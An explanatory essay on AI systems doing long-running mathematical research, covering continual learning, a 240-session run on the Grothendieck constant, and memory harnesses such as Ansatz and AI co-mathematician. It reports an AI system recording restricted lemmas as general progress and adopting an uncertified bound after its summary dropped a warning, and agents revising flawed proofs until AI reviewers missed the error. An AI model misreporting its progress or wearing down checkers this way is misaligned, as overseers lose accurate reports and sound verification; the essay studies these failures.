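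Progress on the first autocorrelation inequality seems to have been incremental. Early attempts used gradient-based optimisation and brought the bound down to about 1.510. The model then switched to linear programming, a standard method for optimising under constraints, and reached 1.504. It made the remaining progress by concentrating on the constraints closest to being violated. Nobody suggested these steps during the run. But this training method depends on a score that rises slightly when an attempt is slightly better, and an unfinished proof rarely provides one.

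Yuksekgonul and colleagues write that they aim to solve "this very problem", so the model's gain is not meant to carry over to others. Training for a new problem starts again from the original weights, and only the solution is kept. Their program for one chip was also faster than the best human entries on three others, which shows that the program was good but not that the model had improved at unrelated problems. Because the training serves a single problem, it hardly matters if the model forgets old abilities, as long as the developer discards the trained add-on afterwards.

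### Task sequences without a reset

Training can also teach a model to work well over a long series of tasks, with its weights fixed once it is in use. In most benchmarks, the harness restores everything to its original state after each task, so an agent never has to deal with problems it caused in earlier tasks. *No Reset* (Romain Froger and colleagues, 2026) changes two established benchmarks, GAIA2 and SWE-Bench Pro, so that conversation history, files and the effects of earlier actions carry over from one task to the next.

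*Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform* (Voss, 2026) reports that agents that scored well on separate tasks became noticeably less reliable when the tasks came in sequence. Froger and colleagues' remedy is to apply reinforcement learning to whole sequences, so that an early action can be rewarded or penalized for its effect on later tasks. Voss reports that this made agents more reliable, including on kinds of task they had not trained on. The paper gives no figures for the decline or the improvement and was still under review in December 2026, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

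*Connect the Dots* (Chen et al., 2026) applies a similar idea to notes. During training, the model alternates between solving a task and updating notes about the environment that later tasks can use. It is hard to decide what to write down before knowing what will be useful, but the model can learn this from how later tasks turn out.

One reason for the lower reliability may be that agents check less as a task goes on. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data analyses, agents took an average of 4.3 fewer steps per request late in a task than early on, relying instead on what they had already built. Resetting the environment partway through helped on tasks where later accuracy had been below 30% and hurt where it had been above 70%. Some of that pattern may be chance, since an unusually bad run tends to be followed by a better one even without a reset.

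Carrying everything forward can also help. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) found that all five agents it compared on research tasks reached their solutions sooner on average when they kept their earlier work. The effect on the quality of the final result varied widely between agents and types of task.

### The dispute over continual learning

AI researchers disagree about whether models need to keep learning in this way and how hard it would be. In June 2025 Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" for language models and predicted that nobody would solve it within the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed on Patel's podcast. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had described continual learning as probably "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted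 that someone would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

The main question is whether a long enough context window can replace changes to the weights. Patel's essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast fairly sets out the case that it can. New employees often take six months to become useful, but a model that could fit those six months into its context might not need to change its weights. Models learn far less from each training example than people do, but training happens once and its benefits reach billions of sessions. On this view, the important factor is how well a model learns within a session, and that has been improving.

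Patel replies that much of what people learn at work cannot be practised in advance. A developer can let a thousand copies of a model attempt the same programming task, but not the same election campaign or court case, so the model has to learn from a few real experiences. He also thinks discarding those experiences is wasteful. He estimates that 30% to 50% of an AI company's computing power goes to serving users, and that its models learn almost nothing from that work.

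The argument about practice is weaker for mathematics, where a thousand copies of a model can work on the same lemma and Lean can check every proof. The argument about waste still applies fully, because a week of failed attempts at an open problem may produce an understanding of it that no textbook contains.

Others doubt that the answer matters much. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects larger systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning without a special solution. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks models could transform the world even if they never learn continually.

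On the evidence available in late 2026, Douglas's prediction has not come true if it refers to learning in the weights. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, a 2026 newsletter essay, still describes continual learning as a huge missing capability. According to the essay, agents work around this with harnesses and large collections of text files, and a model whose weights change every night remains a vision for the future. New research on reusing past work often leaves the weights unchanged too. For example, Shivam's *AI agents are turning past work into test beds and reusable knowledge* describes Google's Dream-RSI, which turns the record of an earlier search into a simulator for testing new search strategies.

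Douglas could reply that notes now help the newest models a great deal and that this is satisfying enough. His wording makes that hard to settle. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) wrote in June that no high-quality benchmark for continual learning existed, so they built one, *Continual Learning Bench*.

The leading chat models do not appear to update their weights from users' sessions in real time. Transformer reports that telling a chatbot it did well has no effect on its weights. Some narrower products come closer. Cursor, a code editor, said in 2025 that it was retraining its autocomplete model several times a day using data on which suggestions users accepted. An accepted suggestion provides a clear reward within seconds, while a failed approach to an open problem provides no reward that quick or clear.

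## A research run of 240 sessions on the Grothendieck constant

From June 16 to July 24, 2026, seven researchers, most of them at the University of Texas at Austin, ran an AI system on a single open problem for about 240 sessions. They wanted to narrow the range of possible values of a number called the Grothendieck constant. The project soon outgrew any context window, so later sessions could build on earlier ones only through what the harness had stored and the team's instructions. Saha, Li and colleagues (2026) published the resulting theorems in *New Lower and Upper Bounds for the Grothendieck Constant* and described separately how the system found them.

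### The constant

The Grothendieck constant, $K_G$, limits the factor by which the answer to an easier version of a hard problem can exceed the true answer. The hard problem starts with a table of numbers $A_{ij}$. Every row gets a sign $x_i$ and every column a sign $y_j$, each either +1 or −1, chosen to make the sum of all the products $A_{ij}x_iy_j$ as large as possible. Computers have no efficient general method for this, but they can efficiently solve a version that replaces each sign with a vector of length 1 and each product $x_iy_j$ with the inner product of the two vectors. The best vector sum is at least as large as the best sign sum, and $K_G$ is the smallest number that the ratio of the first to the second never exceeds, whatever the table. For the table with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), the best signs give 2 and the best vectors give $2\sqrt2$, so $K_G$ is at least 1.414.

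The exact value of the Grothendieck constant is unknown. Jean-Louis Krivine proved in 1977 that it is at most 1.7822 and conjectured that this bound was the exact value. According to MathWorld's *Grothendieck's Constant*, four mathematicians refuted the conjecture in 2011, although they did not say how much the bound could be lowered. The best lower bound, 1.6769, dated from the 1980s and had hardly improved since. In March 2026, *A Lower Bound for Grothendieck's Constant* (Heilman, 2026) raised it by about $10^{-26}$.

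### How rounding schemes give bounds

Upper bounds on $K_G$ come from rounding schemes, which use random numbers to turn the vectors back into signs. Krivine's scheme first transforms the vectors, then divides the space with a random plane and gives +1 to the vectors on one side and −1 to the rest.

The quality of a scheme depends on its correlation function $H(t)$. This is $\pi/2$ times the average product of the signs that the scheme, without the transformation, gives to two vectors with inner product $t$. The function and its inverse can both be written as series:

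$$H(t) = b_1t + b_3t^3 + \cdots, \qquad H^{-1}(z) = a_1z + a_3z^3 + \cdots$$

If a positive number $\gamma$ satisfies $|a_1|\gamma + |a_3|\gamma^3 + \cdots \le 1$, then $K_G \le \pi/(2\gamma)$, so a larger $\gamma$ gives a better bound. For a random plane, $H(t)$ is $\arcsin t$ and its inverse is $\sin z$. Taking absolute values of the coefficients turns the sine into $\sinh$. Solving $\sinh\gamma = 1$ gives $\gamma = \ln(1+\sqrt2)$, or about 0.8814, which yields Krivine's bound of 1.7822.

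Rounding schemes can also give lower bounds. Assaf Naor and Oded Regev proved that the upper bounds from these schemes can come arbitrarily close to the true constant if one may also mix schemes by choosing among several at random. A proof that no scheme or mixture can have a $\gamma$ above some ceiling $\Gamma$ therefore also proves that $K_G \ge \pi/(2\Gamma)$.

### What a new session read

The system combined a reasoning model, which did most of the mathematics, with a coding agent that ran experiments. Its written record included a bulletin, session reports, and an archive of transcripts and experiments. The harness also kept a much shorter curated summary, which each new session read as its working memory. The system rewrote this summary whenever it merged in new results, about 200 times during the run.

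The run made 2,091 calls to the reasoning model. The team estimates that it cost about $5,400 at API prices, or roughly $22 per session. The researchers gave about 40 directives, or one for every six sessions.

Earlier in 2026, the same team had lowered Krivine's bound by $10^{-5}$ in *The Grothendieck Constant is Less Than* $\frac{\pi}{2\log(1+\sqrt2)} - 10^{-5}$ (2026), using OpenAI's Deep Research and Anthropic's Claude Code. For the new run, they gave the system a problem statement with possible directions for both bounds, the framework behind the upper bound they later published, and the machinery for certifying it. The lower bound is therefore better evidence of what the system built up for itself.

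### Six failures with one cause

The system began with the upper bound. It raised $\gamma$ from 0.8814 to about 0.882 and then got stuck. In sessions 12 to 17, it tried six ways to raise $\gamma$ further. All six failed because the system could not cancel the cubic part of $H$ without also reducing the linear part. It recorded and labelled each failure, then started on a seventh variation.

In session 18, the researchers told the system to stop and asked it to find what the failures had in common and prove that no scheme could do much better. Their instructions contained no new mathematics. The problem statement had suggested from the start that a ceiling on $\gamma$ would give a lower bound, and the notes already contained evidence of such a ceiling, but the system had not connected the two.

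Unlike Tao's two mathematicians, the system did not use its failures to change direction until someone told it to. Forgetting can't explain this, because the notes recorded both the failures and the reason for them.

The researchers were right to suspect a general obstruction. Heilman, Jones and Malavolta (2026), in *Primal/Dual Method for the Grothendieck Constant*, have since proved that $K_G$ is at least 1.773, so no scheme can have a $\gamma$ above 0.886. The search had already reached 0.882, so it could have gained at most about 0.004 more.

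Once redirected, the system made progress in the same session. It recognised that Naor and Regev's theorem would convert a ceiling into a lower bound, and it proved a first ingredient that held in every dimension. It also identified the remaining difficulty, which was that the ceilings it could prove covered too few kinds of scheme.

### Partial results that looked like progress

Within days, the system had proved a ceiling of about 0.8866 for schemes that use two random coordinates. Numerical work suggested the true ceiling was nearer 0.8846. Neither number gave a lower bound on $K_G$, because Naor and Regev's theorem requires a ceiling that holds in every dimension and for mixtures.

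Fourteen of the sessions between 32 and 51 tried to extend the result. Each reduced the problem to a smaller lemma, proved that lemma in a restricted setting, and left the general argument unfinished. The restricted results went into the notes, so a session that read the summary would have seen a growing list of proved statements and little sign that the main difficulty had not changed.

The lemmas were correct within their limited scope, but unlike the five stages in the earlier example, they did not combine into a general proof.

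This period did produce some useful facts. The system confirmed from the original paper that it was applying Naor and Regev's theorem with the right constants. It also calculated that any ceiling below 0.93669 would improve on the old lower bound of 1.6769. Since the two-dimensional ceiling was about 0.887, a much cruder argument would be enough if it covered every scheme.

### The inequality found in session 56

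The researchers then intervened again, telling the system that better two-dimensional results were of no interest because only a general ceiling would give a lower bound. They judged that the gap was conceptual and that more computation would not close it, so they asked for several sessions of theory alone.

Session 55 traced which results from the previous weeks depended on which, and found that restricted results had repeatedly been recorded as general progress. Session 56 found that the earlier arguments had not carried over to mixtures because they relied on quantities that do not average. A scheme that uses one rounding method half the time and another the rest of the time has a correlation function that is the average of theirs, so its $b_1$ and $b_3$ are averages too. If the bound on $b_1$ and $b_3$ is a curve, both methods can satisfy it while the mixture, which lies midway between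 them, does not. This cannot happen if the bound is a straight line.

So the system looked for a straight-line constraint on $b_1$ and $b_3$. It required the line to pass through the point for Krivine's random plane, where $b_1 = 1$ and $b_3 = 1/6$. This left a family of candidates, one for each value of a number $\lambda \ge 1/2$ that sets the slope:

$$b_3 \ge (1+\lambda)\,b_1 - \left(\lambda + \tfrac56\right)$$

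If such an inequality holds for every scheme, it gives the ceiling $\Gamma_\lambda = (\lambda+\frac56)/(1+\lambda)$. Smaller values of $\lambda$ give better bounds but are harder to prove.

The system tended to look for the strongest inequality it could prove. In a third intervention, the researchers told it to choose one it could prove completely, certify it and write it up, because the priority was to show that the method gave any new bound. In session 57, the system found that $\lambda = 1$ was much easier than the rest, with the inequality $b_3 \ge 2b_1 - \frac{11}{6}$.

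The ceiling follows in a few lines. For any scheme, $b_1$ is at most 1. The first two coefficients of the inverse series are $a_1 = 1/b_1$ and $a_3 = -b_3/b_1^4$, so an admissible $\gamma$ must satisfy

$$\frac{\gamma}{b_1} + \frac{|b_3|\gamma^3}{b_1^4} \le 1$$

If $b_1$ is at most 11/12, the first term alone keeps $\gamma$ from exceeding 11/12. If $b_1$ is larger, the inequality forces $b_3$ to be at least $2(b_1 - \frac{11}{12})$, which already puts the left side above 1 at $\gamma = 11/12$. In both cases $\gamma \le 11/12$, so $K_G \ge 6\pi/11$, or about 1.7136.

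Proving the inequality itself took most of the work. A scheme uses one function $f$ to choose the signs of the row vectors and another, $g$, for the column vectors. The system replaced them with $h = (f+g)/2$, which is nonzero only where they agree, and $k = (f-g)/2$, which is nonzero only where they disagree. Saha and colleagues show that it is then enough to prove

$$2\|P_1h\|^2 - \|P_3h\|^2 + \|P_3k\|^2 \le \frac{11}{3\pi}$$

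Here $P_1$ and $P_3$ pick out the linear and cubic parts of a function, and the double bars denote their size. If the linear part of $h$ is large, $h$ must also have a cubic part, which counts against it. The cubic part of $k$ is limited because $k$ is zero wherever $f$ and $g$ agree. The remaining inequalities each involve only one random coordinate. A computer checked them with interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range wide enough to contain any rounding error.

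Sessions 58 to 64 checked the proof for errors. They found one substantive gap, in the step from mixtures of finitely many schemes to general mixtures, and filled it with another lemma. They also found a standard inequality applied in the wrong direction and a small range of cases that the computer check had missed. The first complete write-up was ready about a day after session 56 found the new approach.

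### What the researchers verified

The researchers revised the write-up and independently verified the proof of $6\pi/11$. Within a week of the first proof, the system had also reported stronger bounds from smaller values of $\lambda$. Only the system had tested these bounds, and Saha and colleagues did not publish them as theorems.

| $\lambda$ | Ceiling on $\gamma$ | Lower bound on $K_G$ | Status in August 2026 |
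|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11/12 | $6\pi/11 \approx 1.7136$ | Verified by the researchers |
| 0.8 | 49/54 | $27\pi/49 \approx 1.7311$ | Tested only by the system |
| 0.7 | 46/51 | $51\pi/92 \approx 1.7415$ | Tested only by the system |
| 0.5 | 8/9 | $9\pi/16 \approx 1.7671$ | Unproved |

The verified result narrowed the gap between the old bounds by about a third. The published upper bound, 1.7819, is only 0.00035 below Krivine's, but together with the lower bound it established that the first decimal of $K_G$ is 7.

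Both bounds have since been improved. In October Heilman and colleagues used AI tools to prove that $K_G$ lies between 1.773 and 1.7799. Ten days later *Certified Fourier rounding for the real Grothendieck inequality* (Peng, 2026) lowered the upper bound to 1.77987. The new lower bound is higher than $9\pi/16$, so proving every inequality in the system's family would not have been enough to reach it.

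The system's inequality is a simple case of a more general method used by Heilman and colleagues. They obtain lower bounds by assigning weights to the coefficients of the correlation function, with a weight of 1 on $b_1$. The inequality for $\lambda = 1$ corresponds to a weight of $-1/2$ on $b_3$ and zero on the rest, while their search can also put weight on higher coefficients. This doesn't diminish the system's proof, but it shows how much was left to explore beyond the two coefficients it used.

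### A lost warning and a lost theorem

Meanwhile, the stored record failed in another part of the project. In session 4, the system had built a program that quickly estimated the quality of a rounding scheme, with a warning that its scores were uncertified and safe only for exploration. As the system rewrote the summary, it kept the scores but dropped the warning. In session 44, it adopted one of these scores, about 1.7802, as the project's best upper bound. It withdrew the bound 25 days later, in a run that lasted 39 days.

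The system had also lost a result that would have exposed the mistake. In session 8, it had proved a feasibility criterion, a condition that a scheme must meet to be valid. The scheme behind the record did not meet it. But the criterion had disappeared from the summary in a handoff between sessions, so it was not applied. It had to be proved again for the test that finally refuted the record.

The archive still contained both the warning and the criterion. It prevented neither failure because the system made its decisions from the summary, and nothing in the summary indicated that anything was missing. A session that reads "best upper bound: 1.7802" has no reason to search hundreds of transcripts for a warning from session 4.

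Rewriting a summary many times makes this kind of loss likely even if each version is good. If each rewrite has a 99% chance of preserving a particular warning, the warning has a 67% chance of surviving 40 rewrites and a 13% chance of surviving 200. The real rates are unknown, but a warning that affects no decision for weeks is an obvious thing to cut when space is short.

The theorems of Heilman and colleagues and of Peng now imply an upper bound of 1.7802. This does not justify the record, because the scheme behind it was invalid and the system had no proof of the number when it adopted it.

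### Execution, judgement and the research state

The researchers divide long mathematical projects into three activities. Technical execution is carrying out a chosen step, such as proving a lemma or running an experiment. Research judgement is choosing the step. Research-state representation is keeping a current record of what is established, conjectured, refuted and still to be done, in a form short enough to guide the next choice. They found that the system was exceptionally strong at execution and much less reliable at judgement, and that its representation of the research state was fragile.

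The lower bound fits this description well. The system found and proved the straight-line constraint in only a few sessions once it was told to look for a general theorem. But it had been ready to try a seventh variation on six failed attempts, and later to keep proving restricted lemmas. The researchers report that it also tended to favor sharper numbers over more general results.

Heilman had a similar experience with a different model, ChatGPT 5.2. He acknowledges its help with some of the lemmas in his March paper, but adds that many of its strategic suggestions were "of negative value". That is one mathematician's opinion of one model, and newer systems may have better judgement. According to MathWorld, another group credited an AI research agent with finding and proving a lower bound for the complex version of the constant, although nobody had reported an independent review of the proof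 by mid-September.

The researchers attribute the imbalance to how models are trained. Textbooks and papers contain many finished proofs, and developers can train a model on problems with answers that a computer can check. Very little text records why a mathematician gave up on an approach, and a weeks-long project is hard to reproduce in training. The researchers suggest that the same bias affects the summary. Published papers state results and leave out most of the doubts that came up during the work, so a model that rewrites its notes 200 times may gradually make them read like a paper.

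This explanation is plausible, but the run did not test it. The researchers cite evidence that people also drop qualifications when they retell something, and most people did not learn to write from mathematical papers. The loss may come from repeated shortening instead. If training is the cause, a model trained on research logs should write better summaries. If shortening is the cause, the existing model might do well enough with a harness that kept warnings in a separate list and never rewrote them.

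It is also unclear how much judgement the crucial interventions required. The directive in session 18 was in effect a prompt to look for what the failures had in common, and a harness could send that prompt automatically after every few failures. The researchers report that the system often reasoned well at this level when prompted. But an automatic prompt would sometimes interrupt an approach that was about to work. The researchers also had to know that a general ceiling would be more valuable than a slightly better upper bound and, later, that a modest complete proof was more valuable than an ambitious unfinished one.

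### Whether later sessions built on earlier ones

The best evidence that insight accumulated across sessions is the path from session 12 to session 64. Six failures suggested a ceiling. Session 18 found the theorem that would turn that ceiling into a lower bound, and session 55 used several weeks of unsuccessful work to identify why the attempts were failing. Session 56 drew on that diagnosis to choose a constraint that would survive mixing, and later sessions repaired a proof they had not written. The failures were partial progress because the system worked out why they had happened and used the explanation.

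A capable model could have recovered some of this in a fresh session without the notes. The problem statement had pointed towards a ceiling from the beginning, the theorem of Naor and Regev was in the literature, and the target of 0.93669 is $\pi/2$ divided by the old lower bound. The hardest thing to replace would have been the knowledge that arguments based on quantities that do not average had repeatedly failed on mixtures. Even this might have occurred to a fresh session told to prove a ceiling for every scheme and mixture, since an expert might well start by looking for quantities that do average.

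The notes also caused problems. They made restricted lemmas look like progress for fourteen sessions and listed an invalid record as genuine for 25 days. The system had to prove the feasibility criterion twice. A fresh attempt would have avoided inheriting a false record, but without the benefit of the earlier failures.

In *Sharper Bounds for the Complex Grothendieck Constant*, Heilman, Jones and Malavolta (2026) drew on work by the team and others to improve the bounds for the complex version. They were surprised that they could not directly apply the team's high-dimensional rounding schemes there. This is ordinary accumulation, in which mathematicians read a paper and decide what to take from it. It is not evidence that the system itself became better at related problems.

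The researchers report no run without stored notes, so how much the notes contributed is unknown. They describe a single run of their own system, and they had a good result to report. Erasing the notes and repeating the 40 directives would not isolate the notes' effect, because the directives also carried information from earlier sessions. For example, when the researchers asked the system to explain its accumulated failures, they also told it that the upper-bound search had failed and that the failures might have a common cause.

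## Mathematical results with and without a record of earlier work

The Grothendieck team had no run without notes for comparison. But AI systems have worked on at least one famous problem both with and without a record of earlier work. The problem is to place $n$ points in the plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. About eighty years ago Erdős conjectured that the largest possible number of pairs is $n^{1+o(1)}$, which means that for every fixed $\delta > 0$ it is below $n^{1+\delta}$ once $n$ is large enough. In 2026 OpenAI announced a counterexample. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, it came from "a straightforward query to a chatbot". Mathematicians have confirmed the result, although the Mathematical Association of America (MAA) reports that people had to clean up the chatbot's output to make the proof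 readily accessible.

*STELLAR COLOSSEUM* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) describes a second attempt at the same problem. The paper's harness ran Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, without internet access, through 15 rounds of exploration. Each round could draw on partial results, objections and failed attempts from earlier rounds. The run produced a 22-page draft with the same central construction as OpenAI's.

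So one model seems to have needed a single query where another took 15 linked rounds. A record may help a weaker model reach what a stronger one can find in one query, but these two cases are weak evidence for that. OpenAI may have made many queries before the one that worked. Lin and colleagues call their result a draft that pursues such a bound. They started after the conjecture had been settled, and they report no run with independent rounds.

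### What three systems save

*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's system of the same name, which keeps a shared workspace for each project. One agent talks to the mathematician and assigns goals to other agents, which work in parallel. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Ansatz, which divides the work in a similar way but stores its results as a graph. People can inspect and continue that work on a public platform called Ansätze. Like Stellar Colosseum, both harnesses leave the model's weights unchanged.

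| System | What it saves | What checks it | How later work uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI co-mathematician | A working paper with margin notes, code, earlier versions and failed goals | AI reviewers, which must all approve a report | Agents read the shared files and plan new work around recorded failures |
| Stellar Colosseum | The last rejected draft with its objections, and a directory of lemmas, failed approaches, references and observations | AI critics that try to refute each proposal, then a review of the whole proof | The next round receives the draft and the directory |
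| Ansatz | Accepted claims with the claims they depend on, and separately plans, obstacles, counterexamples and dead ends | A fresh AI verifier, before a claim joins the accepted ones | Workers search by keyword, then follow links to related claims |

These designs address some of the failures in the Grothendieck run. Colosseum's directory records where an approach failed and under what conditions a variant might still work. When Ansatz withdraws a claim, it also withdraws every claim recorded as depending on it, so a false record should not survive for 25 days after the system has refuted its basis. This works only if the agents declared the dependency.

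Checking is the weak point in all three systems, because models do most of the checking of other models' work. Zheng and colleagues found that an agent with a flawed argument sometimes kept revising it until the reviewer could no longer detect the error. The flaw remained, and people also found such arguments hard to untangle. In other cases the agents and reviewers never agreed, and the reasoning got worse with each revision.

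Jiang and colleagues measured how much an independent check matters. When the agents that proposed claims also reviewed them, they rejected 3 of 831. A fresh verifier then checked 206 of the accepted claims and rejected 20, or about 10%, which is the error rate assumed in the earlier five-stage example. However, the 206 claims were not a random sample, and the verifier can also be wrong.

### A rejected proof that was worth keeping

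The best example of a saved failure that later proved useful comes from a question about finite groups. Mathematicians often describe a group by generators and relations. A description of a finite group is "just finite" if removing any one relation makes the group infinite. With one generator $a$, the relations $a^4=1$ and $a^6=1$ together describe a group of two elements. Removing either relation leaves a finite group, so this description is not "just finite". The single relation $a^2=1$ describes the same group and is "just finite". Problem 21.10 in the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of open problems in group theory, asks whether every finite group has a "just finite" description.

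Zheng and colleagues describe how the mathematician Marc Lackenby gave this problem to the co-mathematician. The system searched for descriptions that were not just finite and found two, along with a general way to produce more. It then reported that these did not settle the question, since the same groups might have other descriptions. During the review, an AI reviewer found a method that could prove the answer was yes, and the system wrote up a proof. A reviewer found a gap in the proof, so the system marked it as incorrect.

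Lackenby read the rejected draft anyway. He thought the strategy very clever and realised that he knew how to fill the gap. After he explained how, the system wrote a complete proof. He would have had nothing to repair if the harness had thrown away rejected work, but Lackenby, not the system, worked out how to fill the gap.

Another user, Gergely Bérczi, supplied the earlier work himself in a note that he uploaded at the start. AlphaEvolve had failed on the harder cases of his problem but had produced a hint of how to find an inductive formula, which he included in the note. The co-mathematician produced proofs of two of his conjectures, but the proofs were still under detailed human review when Zheng and colleagues wrote.

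Benchmark scores provide less evidence about the value of such records. On the 48 problems of FrontierMath Tier 4, the co-mathematician solved 48%, compared with 19% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it is based on. The co-mathematician had no limit on model calls, while the standard test caps the number of tokens. Four fresh attempts by Gemini at each problem might have solved as many as 57% of them, but Zheng and colleagues report no such comparison. The co-mathematician also began a new project for each problem, so its score could not reflect anything learned from earlier problems.

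Colosseum's results have the same difficulty, but one additional experiment is informative. On 300 theorems from papers in theoretical computer science, Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 30.3% alone and 54.0% with the harness, according to an automated grader. Gemini 3.7 Flash proved 55.0% with the harness. Lin and colleagues then chose one of the two proofs for each theorem. Flash critiqued the first run's proof eight times. They kept that proof if Flash judged it correct at least five times, and otherwise used the second run's. This raised the score to 71.0%. The two runs shared nothing, so the last 16 points came from a second independent attempt and a fairly good way to choose between the proofs.

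### Removing parts of the memory

Jiang and colleagues come closest to testing the memory itself. They ran versions of Ansatz, each with different parts missing, on ten research-level problems from the second batch of First Proof, a benchmark that mathematicians from several fields contribute to.

| Version of Ansatz | Problems passed |
|---|---|
| Reference system | 10, one of them for a partial result |
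| Plain notebook instead of the graph of accepted claims | 8 |
| No graph of plans and failures, and no curator to rank them | 7 |
| Agents review their own claims | 6 |
| No outside advice on strategy | 6 |

The drop from 10 solved problems to 8 probably reflects differences in workers and time rather than the value of the graph. The reference system had ten workers, while the other versions had five, and it also received extra time on the two problems it had not solved. Before that extra time, it had solved the same eight problems as the version with a plain notebook, which had half the workers.

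Removing the graph of plans and failures left one more problem unsolved. Ansatz lost more when it had no independent verifier or no advice on strategy. This fits the Grothendieck run, where the system needed advice as well as notes. But each version has only one result per problem, and every version kept some kind of notes, so the results don't show what Ansatz would do with no memory at all.

The two problems that received extra time had opposite outcomes. On the first, a metric geometry problem, the system had accepted 467 claims by the end of the first run but had not found a solution. It resumed from that saved state and found one after accepting about 120 more claims. This is an example of work continuing across sessions. However, the operators had forced a consultation on the overall approach before the system found the solution, and nobody tried a fresh start with the same advice.

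On the second problem, in probability, the number of accepted claims grew from 984 to 4,102 during a continuation that lasted more than a day, but Ansatz still solved it only partially. This was the one problem of the ten that it never fully solved, and it accounted for more than four-fifths of all accepted claims.

The third batch of First Proof has a similar case. Ansatz, now running GPT-6 Astra, built its largest graph on a problem about geodesic boundaries but failed to solve it. The benchmark's organisers ran Astra on the same problem in a one-shot attempt, which expert referees scored at 0.67, above the 0.5 that counts as correct. Thousands of saved claims therefore don't guarantee an advantage over a fresh start, although the comparison is imperfect because Astra could search the web in that attempt and Ansatz could not.

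Over the whole batch, Ansatz claimed nine solutions and Astra's one-shot attempts produced seven. These totals are not comparable, because Ansatz's own AI verifier accepted its proofs, while human referees judged Astra's.

Ansatz can also search its earlier projects for useful claims, failures and advice. A retrieved claim must be proved again before the new project can rely on it. The agents made 315 such searches on the second batch. Jiang and colleagues point out that this count does not establish that anything retrieved was useful, and that establishing this would require tracing retrieved material into a later proof.

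They also applied Ansatz to twelve open problems and claim complete solutions to five, four of which they report formalising in Lean. Their archive does not include the logs of those runs, so memory's role in them is unknown.

### Four messages about network flow

In July 2026 Dmitry Rybin announced that a conversation with GPT-5.6 Pro had disproved a conjecture of Michel Goemans. The conjecture concerns shipments from one source to several destinations. A planner may split each shipment among several routes, but in practice a shipment often has to stay together on one. If $x_a$ is the load that the split plan puts on link $a$, and $D$ is the largest shipment, a theorem of Dinitz, Garg and Goemans guarantees an unsplit plan with loads

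$$y_a \le x_a + D \quad \text{for every link } a.$$

Goemans conjectured that one can always achieve this without raising the total cost.

*Goemans's Unsplittable-Flow Conjecture* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reproduces Rybin's four messages to the model. Rybin first asked for a structured counterexample, then told the model to continue until it had a complete one. In the third message, Rybin asked for a clear strategy based on a deeper understanding of the problem. In the fourth, which began "It's enough of partial results", Rybin told the model to finish. The messages contained no mathematics beyond the name of the conjecture and the request.

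The counterexample is small enough to check by hand. It has three destinations, which need 15, 10 and 15 units, so $D = 15$. Each destination has a free route and a paid route, and the paid routes cost 2, 3 and 2 per unit. The split plan sends 10, 6 and 10 units by the paid routes and the rest by the free ones, at a total cost of $20 + 18 + 20 = 58$.

In an unsplit plan, any two free routes together overload a link:

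| Destinations using free routes | Lowest possible load on the critical link | Permitted load |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 40 | 24 + 15 = 39 |
| 1 and 3 | 30 | 14 + 15 = 29 |
| 2 and 3 | 25 | 9 + 15 = 24 |

At most one destination can therefore use its free route. Sending a destination's whole shipment by its paid route costs 30, so any permitted plan costs at least 60, which is more than 58. Afrasyab (2026), in *Independence-System Realisations in Single-Source Unsplittable Flow*, confirmed this with a program that checks all eight unsplit plans in exact arithmetic. *Weighted Equitability and Matroid-Constrained Discrepancy* (2026) also treats the conjecture as disproved.

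It is harder to tell whether the model built on its partial results. Ge and colleagues found that it had ruled out thousands of candidate networks by computer and inferred some structural restrictions from those failures, but nothing in the public record connects those restrictions to the network that finally worked. Once it had that network, the model worked more systematically. It made two of the destinations symmetric and derived conditions under which the numbers would give a counterexample. Ge and colleagues later found that these conditions were exactly right for the symmetric case.

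Luck is an unlikely explanation for the last stage. Ge and colleagues calculate that even with the right network, only about one choice of numbers in 1.2 million gives a counterexample. A computer can test millions of choices quickly, but it would first have to find the right network among an enormous number of possible ones.

The conversation counts as a single session here because its early failures could still be in the context window when the last message arrived. It needed no stored notes, but Rybin had to reject three incomplete answers. His contribution was similar in kind to the directives in the Grothendieck run, though much smaller.

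The counterexample became useful for later sessions after people had studied it. Ge and colleagues worked out why the network succeeds by starting from a tree with only one route to each destination and adding shortcuts. They then gave this theory to ChatGPT, which produced six more counterexamples on Rybin's network and others built from 94 different tree shapes. This is close to the benefit for related problems that Tao had said a new session lacks, but it came through a theory that people wrote. Ge and colleagues did not ask ChatGPT for the same counterexamples without the theory, so it might have been able to find some of them anyway.

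### Gowers's two hours and OpenAI's proofs

Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medallist, had already reported in May 2026 that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced a result in a single effort of under two hours. Logic Matters' *On the mathematical abilities of LLMs* (2026) quotes his judgment that the result would make "a perfectly reasonable chapter in a combinatorics PhD". The Decoder reports that the model had no human help with the mathematics.

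A doctoral student who had written that chapter would also be better prepared for the next one. According to The Decoder, Gowers thinks that people who have solved difficult problems themselves gain insights into problem-solving that they could not get from reading. A model with fixed weights that spends two hours producing a proof carries no such insight into later sessions unless somebody saves more than the proof.

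Some chatbot results take several sessions. The Brussels university VUB describes a proof of Ran and Teng's 2024 conjecture that took seven sessions with ChatGPT and four versions. The successive versions served as the record of earlier work. The model was most useful in the search for a proof, while human experts were essential for ensuring it was correct.

OpenAI's larger announcements are difficult to place in either group. Lin and colleagues note that each of the ten results the company announced in August comes with a Lean certificate. A certificate supports the formal statement but does not record how the proof was found. The same proof could have come from one run, from the best of a thousand independent runs, or from a chain in which each run started with the lemmas of the last.

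The same is true of the company's later release of over 700 proofs. One proof might well have used ideas from another, and a log of the runs would show whether it did. Lin and colleagues conclude that differences in disclosure and human involvement make it hard to attribute such results to any one part of a workflow.

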